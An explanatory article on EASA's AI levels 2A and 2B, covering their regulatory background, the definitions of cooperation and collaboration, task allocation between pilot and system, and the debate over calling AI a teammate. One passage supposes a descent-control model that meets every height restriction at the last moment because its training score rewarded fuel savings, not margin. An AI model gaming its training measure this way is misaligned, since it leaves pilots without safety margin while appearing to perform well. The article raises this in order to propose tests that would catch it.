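# Human-AI cooperation and collaboration in EASA's AI Levels 2A and 2B

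## EASA's levels of AI and the documents that define them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts most of the European Union's aviation safety rules. It usually approves software on the assumption that engineers wrote down what the software has to do and can trace its behaviour to those requirements. This approach works badly for a system that learned its behaviour from examples. EASA has therefore been developing separate guidance for what it calls AI-based systems, which in its March 2024 guidance means systems containing at least one machine-learning model.

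That guidance includes a scale of levels that ranks a system by how much deciding and acting it takes over from the end user, the person who operates it in service. A Level 1 system informs or advises, while a Level 3 system runs largely on its own. EASA splits Level 2 into two. At Level 2A, cooperation, the system helps the end user reach the end user's own goal under a predefined division of tasks. At Level 2B, collaboration, the system and the end user pursue a shared goal, share awareness of the situation and can redivide the tasks in real time. EASA uses the term human-AI teaming to cover both.

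### How two people share the work now

EASA's example of a Level 2B system is a virtual co-pilot, software that would take over part of the second pilot's work.

An airliner normally flies with two pilots. On each leg, one is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who typically handles the radio, reads the checklists and watches both the aircraft and the other pilot. The captain has the final say in either role. Much of the safety comes from cross-checking. When the pilot flying sets a new altitude on the autopilot, the pilot monitoring reads it from the display and confirms it aloud. If the speed drifts on the approach, the pilot monitoring calls it out and expects an answer. Airlines train crews to communicate, cross-check and share work in this way, a practice called crew resource management. It originated in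 response to a series of accidents in the 1970s in which flyable aircraft crashed because the whole crew was busy with a minor fault, or because a junior pilot noticed the problem but raised it too timidly.

En-route air traffic controllers often work in pairs too. The executive controller talks to the pilots and issues clearances. The planning controller sits alongside, agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, and looks further ahead for conflicts. Both see the same traffic picture, so each can catch the other's errors. When traffic is light, one person may do both jobs.

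### How EASA approves things

EASA's powers come from the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which covers areas including aircraft design and maintenance, flight operations, crew training, air traffic management and aerodromes. An organisation that asks EASA to approve a system is called the applicant. For a new aircraft type, EASA and the applicant first settle which requirements apply. The applicant then proposes a means of compliance for each requirement, such as a test, an analysis or a recognised industry standard, does the work and submits the evidence. EASA decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

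Air traffic control follows a different route. A control centre introduces new equipment as a change to its whole "functional system", including people and procedures. EASA explains that the provider needs its competent authority's approval for the complete change. EU regulations from 2023 add a certification or declaration step for the equipment itself.

EASA sets out its expectations for AI in a similar form. Each objective is a numbered statement of what the applicant should achieve, and many come with an anticipated means of compliance, EASA's provisional description of how to achieve it. Under Objective CO-01, for example, the applicant should list the end users with their roles and expected expertise, and state for each one whether the teaming with the system is cooperation, collaboration or neither. Under Objective CO-04, the applicant should produce a concept of operations, which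 describes who uses the system, for which tasks and under which conditions. The applicant then assigns the system a level and justifies the choice under Objective CL-01. The level helps determine which of the remaining objectives apply.

### Four functions and six levels

EASA built the levels on a paper that the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They started from a four-stage account of how people process information and matched each stage to a function that a machine could perform. In EASA's summary the four are:

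- information acquisition, which is sensing and registering data;
- information analysis, which covers working memory and inference;
- decision-making, the selection of one option from several;
- action implementation, the carrying out of that choice.

The collision-avoidance equipment on today's airliners, which contains no machine learning, shows why the four functions should be rated separately. The equipment interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out whether any are on a collision course, and selects a manoeuvre such as "climb". On most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, while on some newer Airbus types the autopilot can fly it. Only the fourth function, carrying out the manoeuvre, differs between the two cases, and a single score for how automated the equipment is would hide that difference. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore gave each function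 its own scale from low to high.

EASA made two further distinctions. It took the first from HARVIS, a European research project that in 2019 separated automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function automatically. EASA then divided the automatic cases by how closely the end user oversees them. This is a question of authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. The table shows the resulting levels as they appear in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024.

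| Level | EASA's name | What the system contributes | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Support in acquiring and analysing information | Full | A tool that predicts an aircraft's rate of climb for a controller |
| 1B | Human assistance | Support in deciding | Full | A radio aid that suggests the next frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Decisions under the end user's direction, and automatic action | Full | An assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach to land |
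| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Automatic decisions and actions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot sharing the flight with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Automatic decisions and actions, with a person able to step in | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose single operator ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Automatic decisions and actions with nobody overseeing them | Not applicable | A delivery drone that flies with no one watching |

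The examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA, and climb-rate prediction is one of its worked use cases. EASA gives no example for Level 3B in Issue 02, so the delivery drone only illustrates the definition.

The four functions distinguish the lower AI levels better than the higher ones. From 1A to 1B the system moves from analysis to decisions, and at 2A it begins to act. The levels above 2A add no further function. A 2B system and a 3B system both decide and act, but they differ in how much control the end user keeps. The split between 2A and 2B therefore comes from EASA, which added it while writing its Level 2 guidance, rather than from the 2000 model.

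The border between Levels 1 and 2 is also less clear than the table suggests. EASA writes in its overview that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but in its classification notes it allows that a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically, and calls this irrelevant to the level. However, in the same notes EASA classifies a system as Level 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action the end user chose. The approach assistant in the table is EASA's example of such a system, and an applicant could reasonably argue that it is Level 1.

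Aviation grades danger separately from the AI level, using an assurance level that for airborne equipment runs from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure has no effect on safety). EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would at first accept machine learning only outside the two most critical grades, A and B, and the equivalent grades in air traffic management. It set a stricter limit, grade D, for unsupervised learning, which uses training data without labels. Machine learning is therefore excluded from some functions for now, whatever their AI level.

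EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user or having any link to a decision. Software that cleans up a sensor signal in the background would presumably qualify. EASA presented this paper to the directors general of civil aviation of Asia and the Pacific in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026, at a regional conference of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. EASA attributes all four levels to its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, but in Issue 02 it had counted only three in the Roadmap, so Level 0 looks like a later addition.

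mefby's personal blog *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes the same Level 0 in EASA's newest draft, Proposed Issue 03. According to the blog, 2A and 2B keep their places, but EASA's terminology may have changed. The blog uses "human-AI teaming" for 2B alone, whereas Issue 02 used it for all of Level 2. A blog is weak evidence for a change of definition, but EASA itself also left out "teaming" in Kuala Lumpur, where it labelled Level 2 "human-AI cooperation or collaboration".

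### From concept paper to draft rule

EASA uses concept papers to publish its expectations before any rule exists. The first one on machine learning, published in December 2021, covered only Level 1. In 2023 EASA published a proposed Issue 02 and opened it to comment for ten weeks. The final Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024, according to slides by EASA's representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2, and only for models that stop learning before approval.

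The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation so that they must be taken into account in future aviation rules on AI safety components.

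EASA is doing this through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis for the work, so the 2A/2B split could enter regulation. The task has four parts: a general framework, generic means of compliance and guidance for that framework, adaptations for the aviation domains that Article 108 covers, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. EASA intends to amend seventeen regulations or regulatory frameworks, including those on pilot and controller licensing.

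The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. In it, EASA proposes "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped develop it included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

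The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI will be covered later. *Christmas Challenge*, a post on the drone-sector blog 120magl, adds that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The omission of generative AI leaves an awkward gap for Level 2B, because the virtual co-pilot in EASA's own example talks with the pilot in natural language, and generative AI is the obvious technology for that today.

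EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft completes the technical scope of the Roadmap by adding Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason over explicitly stated knowledge). EASA's consultation page still lists the paper as "Proposed Issue 3".

The rulemaking has moved more slowly. Comments on the NPA were first due by February 2026, but the consultation did not close until March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. The second NPA, which is to adapt the general framework to each aviation domain, was also still to come. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that it was planned for 2026.

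### What binds anyone today

The level scheme is not binding in itself. Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA states in it that the contents do not guarantee final approval. Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 are drafts. Even after adoption, detailed specifications are what EU lawyers call soft law. EASA issues them by its own decision, and they become binding when a regulation, or the agreed requirements for a particular project, refers to them. The second NPA therefore deserves the most attention, because it deals with the regulations themselves.

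The binding rules are those of ordinary aviation law, which apply to a system containing a neural network as they do to any other. For example, an airline jet in Europe must carry two pilots, however capable its software is.

The concept papers can already bind a particular company if EASA brings their content into its certification project. EASA can do this through a Certification Review Item (a record of an issue that EASA and the applicant have to settle) or a special condition (an extra requirement for a feature that the existing specifications did not foresee). An applicant has to meet a special condition to get the certificate. In the 2023 Roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to projects through special conditions. But Issue 02 was still a draft then, and EASA was describing systems for "end-user support", which sounds like Level 1, so the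 report is not evidence that anyone has taken a Level 2B system through certification.

The systems developers were showing in September 2026 fit the same pattern. One finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in Cologne was FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew organise information and compare options. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would make FOR-DEC AI a Level 1B system on EASA's scale.

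## How cooperation and collaboration are defined

EASA defines cooperation and collaboration twice in Issue 02, once in the introduction and once at the start of its human factors guidance on teaming. Both definitions of cooperation mean the same thing, but those of collaboration differ on the goal, which is the first criterion EASA uses to distinguish Level 2B from Level 2A.

### Four differences

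In the introduction, EASA describes cooperation as a process in which the system "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". In collaboration, the end user and the system work jointly "to achieve a predefined shared goal and solve a problem through co-constructive approach". "Co-constructive" roughly means that they build the solution together, each adding to the other's proposals. The rest of the two definitions covers the division of tasks, communication and situation awareness (a person's perception and understanding of what is happening and what will happen next).

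| | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end user's own | Shared and predefined |
| Division of tasks | Predefined, with the end user directing | Open to change in real time, along with the strategy |
| Situation awareness | Sharing not implied | The system must be able to share it |
| Communication | Not "paramount", but the system reports its decisions and actions | "Paramount" |

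The last two rows only partly separate the levels. Cooperation does not require shared awareness or much communication, but EASA does not rule them out. A Level 2A system could keep a detailed picture of the flight and discuss it at length without becoming Level 2B. Both abilities are necessary for Level 2B but not sufficient, so only the goal and the division of tasks can distinguish a Level 2A system that has both from a Level 2B system.

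EASA's example of a Level 2B goal is "manage flight profile". During a descent, the system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. This division of tasks doesn't require Level 2B, since autothrottles already hold a speed while the pilot flies by hand.

The difference between cooperation and collaboration appears when the plan stops working. Suppose a controller has told the crew to be down to 10,000 feet by a certain point, but a tailwind is carrying the aircraft there too fast for it to descend in time. A cooperating system assigned to hold the speed keeps holding it, and the pilot has to notice the problem. A collaborating system would also track the height restriction. It would warn the pilot and suggest a solution, perhaps using more airbrake, or letting the system take over the descent while the pilot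 asks the controller for more room.

EASA lists five abilities that a system needs for collaboration: sharing elements of situation awareness, spotting and diagnosing abnormal situations, judging whether the end user's proposed solution is relevant, negotiating or arguing, and adapting. It expects Level 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems, but it wrote the collaboration objectives for Level 2B with a "system of systems" in mind. A developer that moves from 2A to 2B must therefore build a much larger product.

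### A looser version of collaboration

EASA's human factors guidance again describes the human and the system as working jointly towards a common goal, but adds in brackets "or work individually on a defined goal". It does not explain who defines this goal or whose goal it is.

EASA's 2023 draft of Issue 02 describes two ways for the human and the system to collaborate. They can work towards an agreement together, with the system proposing alternatives if their goals are inconsistent. Or each can work alone and, when ready, share a solution for the other's agreement, with the system arguing for its own answer.

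Having the pilot and the system work separately first can be a good idea. If a passenger falls seriously ill, for example, each could choose a diversion airport before they compare choices. Each choice is then an independent check on the other. A pilot who sees the system's choice first may look for reasons to agree with it.

If this is all EASA means, the words in brackets do little harm. The pilot and the system share the goal of finding a suitable place to land, and they still have to agree on one. But a reader with only Issue 02 could read the words much more broadly. A Level 2A assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach also works individually on a defined goal. On the broad reading, the goal no longer separates the levels. Shared awareness and communication can only rule a system out of 2B, so the classification would depend almost entirely on whether the system can redivide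 tasks in real time. Even then, a system that never exchanges proposals with anyone would fall outside 2B, because EASA keeps the "co-constructive approach" in both versions.

The introduction seems the more carefully considered text. The 2023 draft had the same bracketed words there, but EASA removed them for the final version and replaced "common goal" with "predefined shared goal". EASA also edited the paragraph that still has the brackets, cutting a phrase about sharing "ideas and expectations", so keeping them may not have been an oversight. An applicant whose case for Level 2B depends on the looser wording would be wise to raise it with EASA early.

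EASA's scientific advisers view the levels more favourably. At EASA's AI Days in July 2024, Peter Hecker, chair of the EASA Scientific Committee of 11 international experts, called the distinction between cooperation and collaboration "highly relevant". The committee's AI task force had compared EASA's levels with schemes for cars, trains, drones and medicine, and Hecker said EASA's had "clear boundaries". The boundary between 2A and 2B is less clear than this suggests, because EASA gives two versions of it in the same document.

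### Changes since the 2023 draft

The 2023 draft already distinguished cooperation from collaboration, with the same four differences. Besides changing the goal in the introduction, EASA made two main changes for the final Issue 02. It added a definition of "goal" and separate terms for the full set of tasks that either side may receive and the tasks that the system has at a given moment. It also stopped attributing situation awareness to the machine. In the draft, EASA had asked for systems that build their own "situational awareness". The final version uses "situation representation" for the machine's equivalent and keeps the phrase "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading.

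EASA has been less consistent about what to call Level 2 as a whole. The foreword to the 2023 draft calls it "human-machine collaboration", although the same draft uses "collaboration" for 2B alone, and two pages later the name is "human-machine teaming". Issue 02 uses "human-AI teaming", and Unmanned Airspace reported the same name when EASA published NPA 2025-07. When EASA (2026) announced Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, it described Issue 02's Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" instead of "human-AI teaming".

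The split seems to have survived in both newer drafts. In a summary of the NPA, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* lists 2A as "directed automatic decisions" and 2B as "supervised collaboration". According to 120magl, EASA's proposed specification on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, covers shared situation awareness and dynamic task allocation, both of which belong to 2B in Issue 02. The definitions mefby gives for both levels in Proposed Issue 03 are almost the same as the old ones.

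Both sources are blog summaries, and neither quotes the definition of collaboration in full. They are decent evidence that EASA has kept the distinction between cooperation and collaboration, but they are unreliable on the exact wording, so it is unclear whether the bracketed words remain.

### Older uses of the two words

Researchers distinguished cooperation from collaboration long before EASA did, particularly in studies of how people learn in groups. EASA cites no source where it states its definitions, so a resemblance to earlier definitions does not show that EASA borrowed from them.

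Jeremy Roschelle and Stephanie Teasley (1995), in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, studied the talk and gestures of pairs of students working with a computer simulation of velocity and acceleration to see how two people come to share an understanding of a problem. They described collaboration as a continuing attempt to build and maintain a shared conception of the problem, including the goal, the current state and the available moves. In cooperative work, by contrast, partners divide the labour and each is responsible for a part.

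Pierre Dillenbourg (1999) made a similar distinction in *What Do You Mean by 'Collaborative Learning'?* Cooperating partners split the work, solve their parts separately and combine the results, while collaborating partners do the work together. He added that collaborators also divide labour. One may work on the problem while the other watches for mistakes, but they swap these roles often and without planning to. This resembles EASA's contrast between a predefined division of tasks and one that can change in real time.

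This research has no obvious counterpart to EASA's contrast between goals. For EASA, cooperation serves one member's goal, but students who split an assignment into parts are cooperating in Dillenbourg's sense even though they all want the assignment done. EASA's bracketed words also allow each member to work alone and bring a solution to the other, which looks more like Dillenbourg's cooperation than his collaboration.

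Research on people working with machines uses the words in yet another way. In *Towards a Cognitive Approach to Human–Machine Cooperation in Dynamic Situations*, the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc (2001) gave a deliberately minimal definition of cooperation. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals that can interfere with the other's, and each tries to manage that interference to make the other's work, or the common task, easier. They need not have a common goal. Cooperation in this sense ranges from small adjustments during an action to maintaining a shared understanding of plans and roles, which EASA would call collaboration. Studies with "cooperation" in the title may therefore be useful to a designer looking for evidence on Level 2B.

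### Whether a machine can be a teammate

In Issue 02, EASA predicts that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". One page later, it explains that it uses the term "situation representation" to "avoid personification of AI". The two statements are in tension, though not strictly contradictory, because "teammates" suggests people. People outside EASA disagree about whether to describe AI in human terms.

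One of the guiding principles of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) AI safety roadmap is "Do NOT Personify AI". Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientist for AI, presented the principles at the July 2024 event, shortly before the roadmap was due, and explained that the FAA views AI as "a tool, not an intelligent being". The principle concerns how to describe AI, and Pham did not argue against systems that share tasks with a pilot. He also said that the FAA wants to work with EASA towards accepting each other's design approvals. A manufacturer that describes its product to EASA as a teammate may still have to describe it to the FAA as a tool.

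In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues tried to specify what a machine would have to do to be a team player. They began with people, who usually have an unspoken agreement in joint activity to keep the work coordinated and to relax their own short-term goals when the common goal requires it. They called this agreement the Basic Compact. Team members also have to be predictable, accept direction and keep repairing their common understanding. The paper presents these requirements as hard problems for machines, and some of them, notably negotiation, appear in EASA's list of abilities for collaboration.

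They also pointed out that some of the requirements conflict. A machine that adapts more to the situation becomes harder for its partner to predict. This is a difficulty for Level 2B, where EASA wants the division of tasks to change during the flight. A pilot who is unsure which tasks the system is handling may be worse off than one with a less flexible system.

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2021) accepted the idea of a human-AI team in *Human-AI Teaming*, a report for the US Air Force. People and AI systems increasingly depend on each other to complete tasks, and research on human teams offers ways to study that dependence. The committee did not conclude that the team members are equals, and held that people should remain in charge. A captain and a first officer are also a team, even though the captain outranks the first officer.

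Critics think calling a machine a teammate does harm. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass (2007) argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* that people expect things of a teammate that a robot lacks, such as a willingness to put the group's interests before its own. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2022) argued in *Human-Centered AI* that designers who aim for a teammate end up imitating people, neglect what computers do better and make it less clear who is responsible. He prefers to think of AI as powerful tools under human control.

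In January 2026, *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reported on a joint position paper from the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, under a headline that called human control "non-negotiable". Taken literally, the demand that AI support decision-making without replacing it would limit AI to Level 1, because a Level 2A system already makes some decisions automatically, though under the pilot's direction.

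Most people in this dispute agree that the machine is not a person and that a human should stay in charge. They mainly disagree about what the word "teammate" leads people to expect, and the critics have a good point. A first officer who notices that the fuel is low will mention it even if nobody asked him to watch it. A pilot who has come to think of an AI system as a colleague might expect the same, and take the lack of a warning to mean that the fuel is fine, even if the system was never given the fuel data.

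The word "tool" can also mislead, because a tool does not need to be told when the plan changes. A pilot who decides to divert without telling a Level 2B system may find it still working towards the old destination. The blog mefby compares Level 2A to a smart power tool and Level 2B to a genuine teammate. It also reports that EASA now uses "human-AI teaming" only for 2B, which would fit this comparison. If the report is right, EASA no longer regards a cooperating (Level 2A) system as a member of a team.

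### What it means for a goal to be shared

The tool view is most convincing as an objection to the idea of a shared goal. In Issue 02, EASA defines a goal as "a predefined higher-level purpose towards which the teaming effort is directed". The applicant sets this purpose during design. The system does not choose it and cannot decide to abandon it, so it is not obvious in what sense the pilot and the system share a goal.

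A definition that only requires the pilot and the system to work towards the same result is too weak to be useful, because almost any Level 2A system and its user would meet it. An autothrottle and a pilot, for example, both work towards a stable approach.

Philosophers usually set a much stricter standard than EASA does. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Michael Bratman held that people who act together each intend that they do the activity together, respond to each other's intentions and are committed to helping each other. He called this "cooperative", but in EASA's vocabulary it would have to be collaboration. By that standard, a Level 2B system would need intentions and commitments. EASA can hardly mean that, since it avoids attributing even awareness to the machine.

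A more workable answer is based on how the system uses the goal. In the descent with the tailwind, the cooperating system kept to its target speed, while the collaborating system used the purpose of the descent to judge whether that speed still made sense. An applicant could test for this in a simulator by disrupting the plan and checking whether the system detects the problem and proposes something better, without taking a view on machine intentions.

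On this account, though, "shared goal" mostly sums up the other three rows of the table and is not a separate mark of Level 2B. To detect that the plan is failing, the system needs a picture of the situation that it can compare with the pilot's. To propose a change, it has to communicate, and if the remedy is to hand over a task, it must redivide the work in real time. An applicant can write in a concept of operations that the pilot and the system have the same goal, but the claim means little unless the system has these abilities.

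To be useful, the goal the applicant states must also be broad enough to remain valid through ordinary changes of plan and narrow enough that someone can tell when the system is failing at it. "Land at Munich" is too narrow, because it stops being the goal as soon as the captain diverts to Salzburg, and a system that could not drop it would be a nuisance. "Manage flight profile" still applies after the diversion. "Complete the flight safely" applies in almost any situation, but it is too broad, since it is also the purpose of other equipment such as smoke detectors.

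Even with a well-chosen goal, the pilot and the system may have different priorities. When both are managing the flight profile, for example, the system may choose the most economical descent, which often starts late with the engines at idle, while a pilot who expects bad weather may prefer to start early and have some margin. In its guidance on explanations, EASA notes that a system may be trading off operational needs, economics and risk, and suggests that an explanation could include the trade-off and the goal behind a decision. EASA also allows for airlines to customise a system, in which case the pilot may actually be disagreeing with the airline's fuel policy. The "inconsistent goals" in the 2023 draft make sense if the pilot and the system share an overall purpose but differ over what to give up for it.

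Machine learning makes a shared goal harder to demonstrate, because developers train a model against something they can measure, which may not fully capture the goal the applicant wrote down. A model rewarded for saving fuel and meeting height restrictions might learn to meet every restriction at the last possible moment, because its score didn't favour leaving a margin. It would do well on ordinary descents but leave the pilot no room on a difficult one. To show that the system shares the pilot's goal, the applicant would have to test it on descents where it could score well while flying badly.

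## Dividing tasks between the person and the system

Before an applicant can divide work between a person and a system, it has to break the work down into EASA's three layers, which from top to bottom are goals, high-level tasks and tasks. A high-level task is "a cluster of tasks contributing to achieving a goal", and is the highest level at which the person and the system interact. A task is any discrete and complete activity that contributes to a high-level task. In the descent example, the goal is to manage the flight profile, the high-level task is to descend the aircraft, and the tasks include operating the throttles and the airbrakes.

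EASA wants the applicant to list each end user's goals and high-level tasks first, and then to split the high-level tasks in the concept of operations as finely as necessary. It does not prescribe a method for doing this. One possible method is hierarchical task analysis, which starts from a goal and divides it repeatedly into smaller steps. SafeTeam, an EU-funded project on digital assistants for pilots and controllers, begins its design method with this analysis and with interviews, according to *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*, a project report on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) similarly starts from the idea that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft. Under this framework, designers may have to break down a broad task such as navigation before they can set requirements for the automation and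 the pilot.

SafeTeam traces its subject to Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who in 1951 compared what people and machines are each good at. A comparison like that tends to give every task a permanent owner. EASA's principles for human-AI teaming let the owner change:

- Each task should be discrete and complete.
- A goal may take one task or several.
- The end user and the system may each have several tasks at once.
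- A task may belong to the end user at one time and to the system at another.
- A task may not belong to both at the same time.

At Level 2, the end user has to be able to monitor the system's tasks and intervene in them, so the last rule cannot mean that the pilot ignores what the system is doing. The rule only works if monitoring the speed counts as a different task from controlling it. Airline crews already divide these tasks between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring.

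### What is fixed and what can change

In EASA's terms, the allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that may go to either the end user or the system, and the allocation pattern is the set of tasks the system has at a particular moment. EASA's example is a system that manages altitude. Its scheme includes moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending and retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, and setting thrust. In cruise, its pattern may consist only of monitoring and managing speed to maintain altitude. In the initial climb, the pattern may include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed.

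It is tempting to summarise the two levels as fixed allocation at 2A and flexible allocation at 2B, but this is only half right:

| | Level 2A | Level 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation scheme | Fixed | Fixed |
| Allocation pattern | Predefined | Dynamic |

Even a Level 2B system can therefore take over only the tasks that the applicant included in the scheme. If the applicant left out the radio, for example, the system cannot take it over in flight, however busy the pilot is.

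It can be hard to tell which tasks belong in a scheme. EASA restricts the altitude system to functions that affect altitude, yet its climb pattern includes the ailerons, which mainly bank the aircraft. Banking does affect altitude, since a banked wing supports less of the weight, but by that argument almost any flight control would belong in the scheme. An applicant would do better to list the tasks individually than to describe them by purpose. EASA also uses its terms inconsistently. Objective CO-04 calls for the allocation pattern, but its anticipated means of compliance calls for the scheme, so it is safest to document both.

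EASA does not say explicitly whether a predefined pattern may change with the phase of flight. Its definition of cooperation refers to "a predefined task allocation pattern". "Predefined" probably means that the applicant settles the patterns, and the conditions for moving between them, before the flight. The singular "pattern" could instead mean one pattern for the whole flight, but that is hard to reconcile with EASA's examples. The approach assistant, EASA's own example of Level 2A, has no tasks in cruise. The altitude example also has two patterns within one scheme, although EASA does not give that system a level. If the patterns can change, a Level 2A system could take over the flaps at the start of every approach and give them back after every landing.

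A system is harder to classify if it has two predefined patterns for dividing tasks and a button that lets the pilot switch between them at any time. The applicant knows both patterns in advance but not when the pilot will switch. That alone can't make the system Level 2B, because anything with an on/off switch would then qualify, since the pilot decides when to turn it on. For the pattern to count as dynamic, something more has to happen in flight, such as the pilot and the system settling on a division that suits the situation.

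### Speed and pitch in the descent

The division in EASA's descent example follows the rule because the pilot and the system share no controls. The system controls the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot controls attitude and trim. Attitude includes pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon, and trim holds an attitude without constant pressure on the controls. But an aircraft's speed depends on both pitch and thrust, so the pilot and the system both affect it.

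Suppose the pilot controls an airliner's descent path while the system controls its speed. The engines are at idle, and drag equals one-seventeenth of the aircraft's weight. If we ignore the little thrust that remains at idle, the aircraft holds a constant speed on a path about 3.4 degrees below the horizontal, where the pull of gravity along the path balances the drag. If the pilot lowers the nose and steepens the path to 4.5 degrees, the aircraft accelerates at g × (sin 4.5° − 1/17), or about 0.19 metres per second squared, and gains roughly 22 knots every minute. The system cannot reduce thrust any further, so to hold the speed it must extend the airbrakes until the drag is about a third higher. If the airbrakes cannot produce that much drag, the system fails at its task because of something the pilot did while performing a different one.

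Thrust also affects pitch. On an airliner with engines under the wings, extra thrust pushes the nose up, so the pilot may have to correct the pitch each time the system adds power. Existing autopilots also change which control they use to hold the speed. In one common descent mode, the engines stay at idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. Under EASA's division of tasks, the pilot would be in charge of the speed in this mode.

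The rule against double allocation therefore works well for controls, where it prevents two members from moving the same lever, but poorly for results such as speed. An applicant could give speed and pitch to the same member, or attach limits to each task. For example, the system could hold 280 knots only while the flight path angle stays within a set range, and warn the pilot before the airbrake is fully extended.

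The pilot can also keep control of thrust. In *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation*, 24 cadet pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator three times: with full automation, with only the automatic thrust off, and by hand. The experiment addressed the concern that pilots who only supervise during cruise become less vigilant. A designer might therefore leave the pilot a task that the system could do, just to keep the pilot involved.

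### Changing the division during the flight

Under Objective HF-09, a system with a dynamic task allocation pattern should be able "to modify and/or to accept the modification of task allocation pattern", instantaneously or for a short time. EASA compares this with the roles of two pilots today, which come from airline policy and crew resource management. With a collaborating system, roles and tasks would be defined during development. Decisions that now rest largely with an airline's flight operations department would thus move towards the manufacturer's engineers.

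The airline would keep some influence. EASA lists three things for the applicant to consider:

- context-sensitive allocation, in which the division suits the situation, such as a time-critical problem or the choice of a diversion airport;
- customisation, in which the operator tailors the system to its own needs;
- live adjustment, in which the system changes the division in real time.

Customisation by the airline before the flight does not make a pattern dynamic, and a Level 2A system could also offer it. However, it gives pilots more to learn. Two airlines might assign the radio differently on the same aircraft, and a pilot who moved from one to the other would have to unlearn a habit. The FAA instead recommends reducing the number of automation modes, settings and combinations that pilots have to manage.

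Changes to the division of tasks during a flight can be large or small. EASA suggests that the pilot could make a large change by telling the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight. In a smaller change, a pilot who is busy on the radio could ask the system to perform a check. However, a pilot who is talking to a controller cannot ask the system for help aloud at the same time, so the pilot would need a button, or the system would have to offer help.

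The pilot starts the change in both examples. The "and/or" in HF-09 seems to leave the choice to the applicant, so a system that only accepts the pilot's changes would meet the wording. However, EASA describes the system as making live adjustments, so an applicant relying on the narrower reading should expect questions. Whoever starts the change, EASA expects both the end user and the system to stay involved in the decision and to know how well the other understands the situation. The end user always has the right to override the system.

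HF-09 does not specify whether the system may decline a task, but sometimes it should. If a pilot hands over the radio just after the system has lost its audio feed and the system accepts, nobody will be listening. Under Objective HF-06, the system should detect its own failures, but only within its current allocation pattern, which does not include the radio until the system accepts it. An applicant would be wise to have the system check that it can perform a task before accepting it, even though EASA does not ask for this.

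### The number of divisions to check

A dynamic pattern also requires much more evidence. Suppose a scheme contains six tasks, each of which can go independently to the person or the system. There are 2^6 = 64 possible patterns. Each can change into any of the other 63, which gives 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible switches. Even if only one task can move at a time, there are still 64 × 6 = 384.

By comparison, a Level 2A system with one predefined pattern for each of four phases (climb, cruise, descent and approach) has at most four patterns. Flying the phases in order involves three switches between patterns. A go-around, in which the crew abandons the approach and climbs away, adds a fourth switch.

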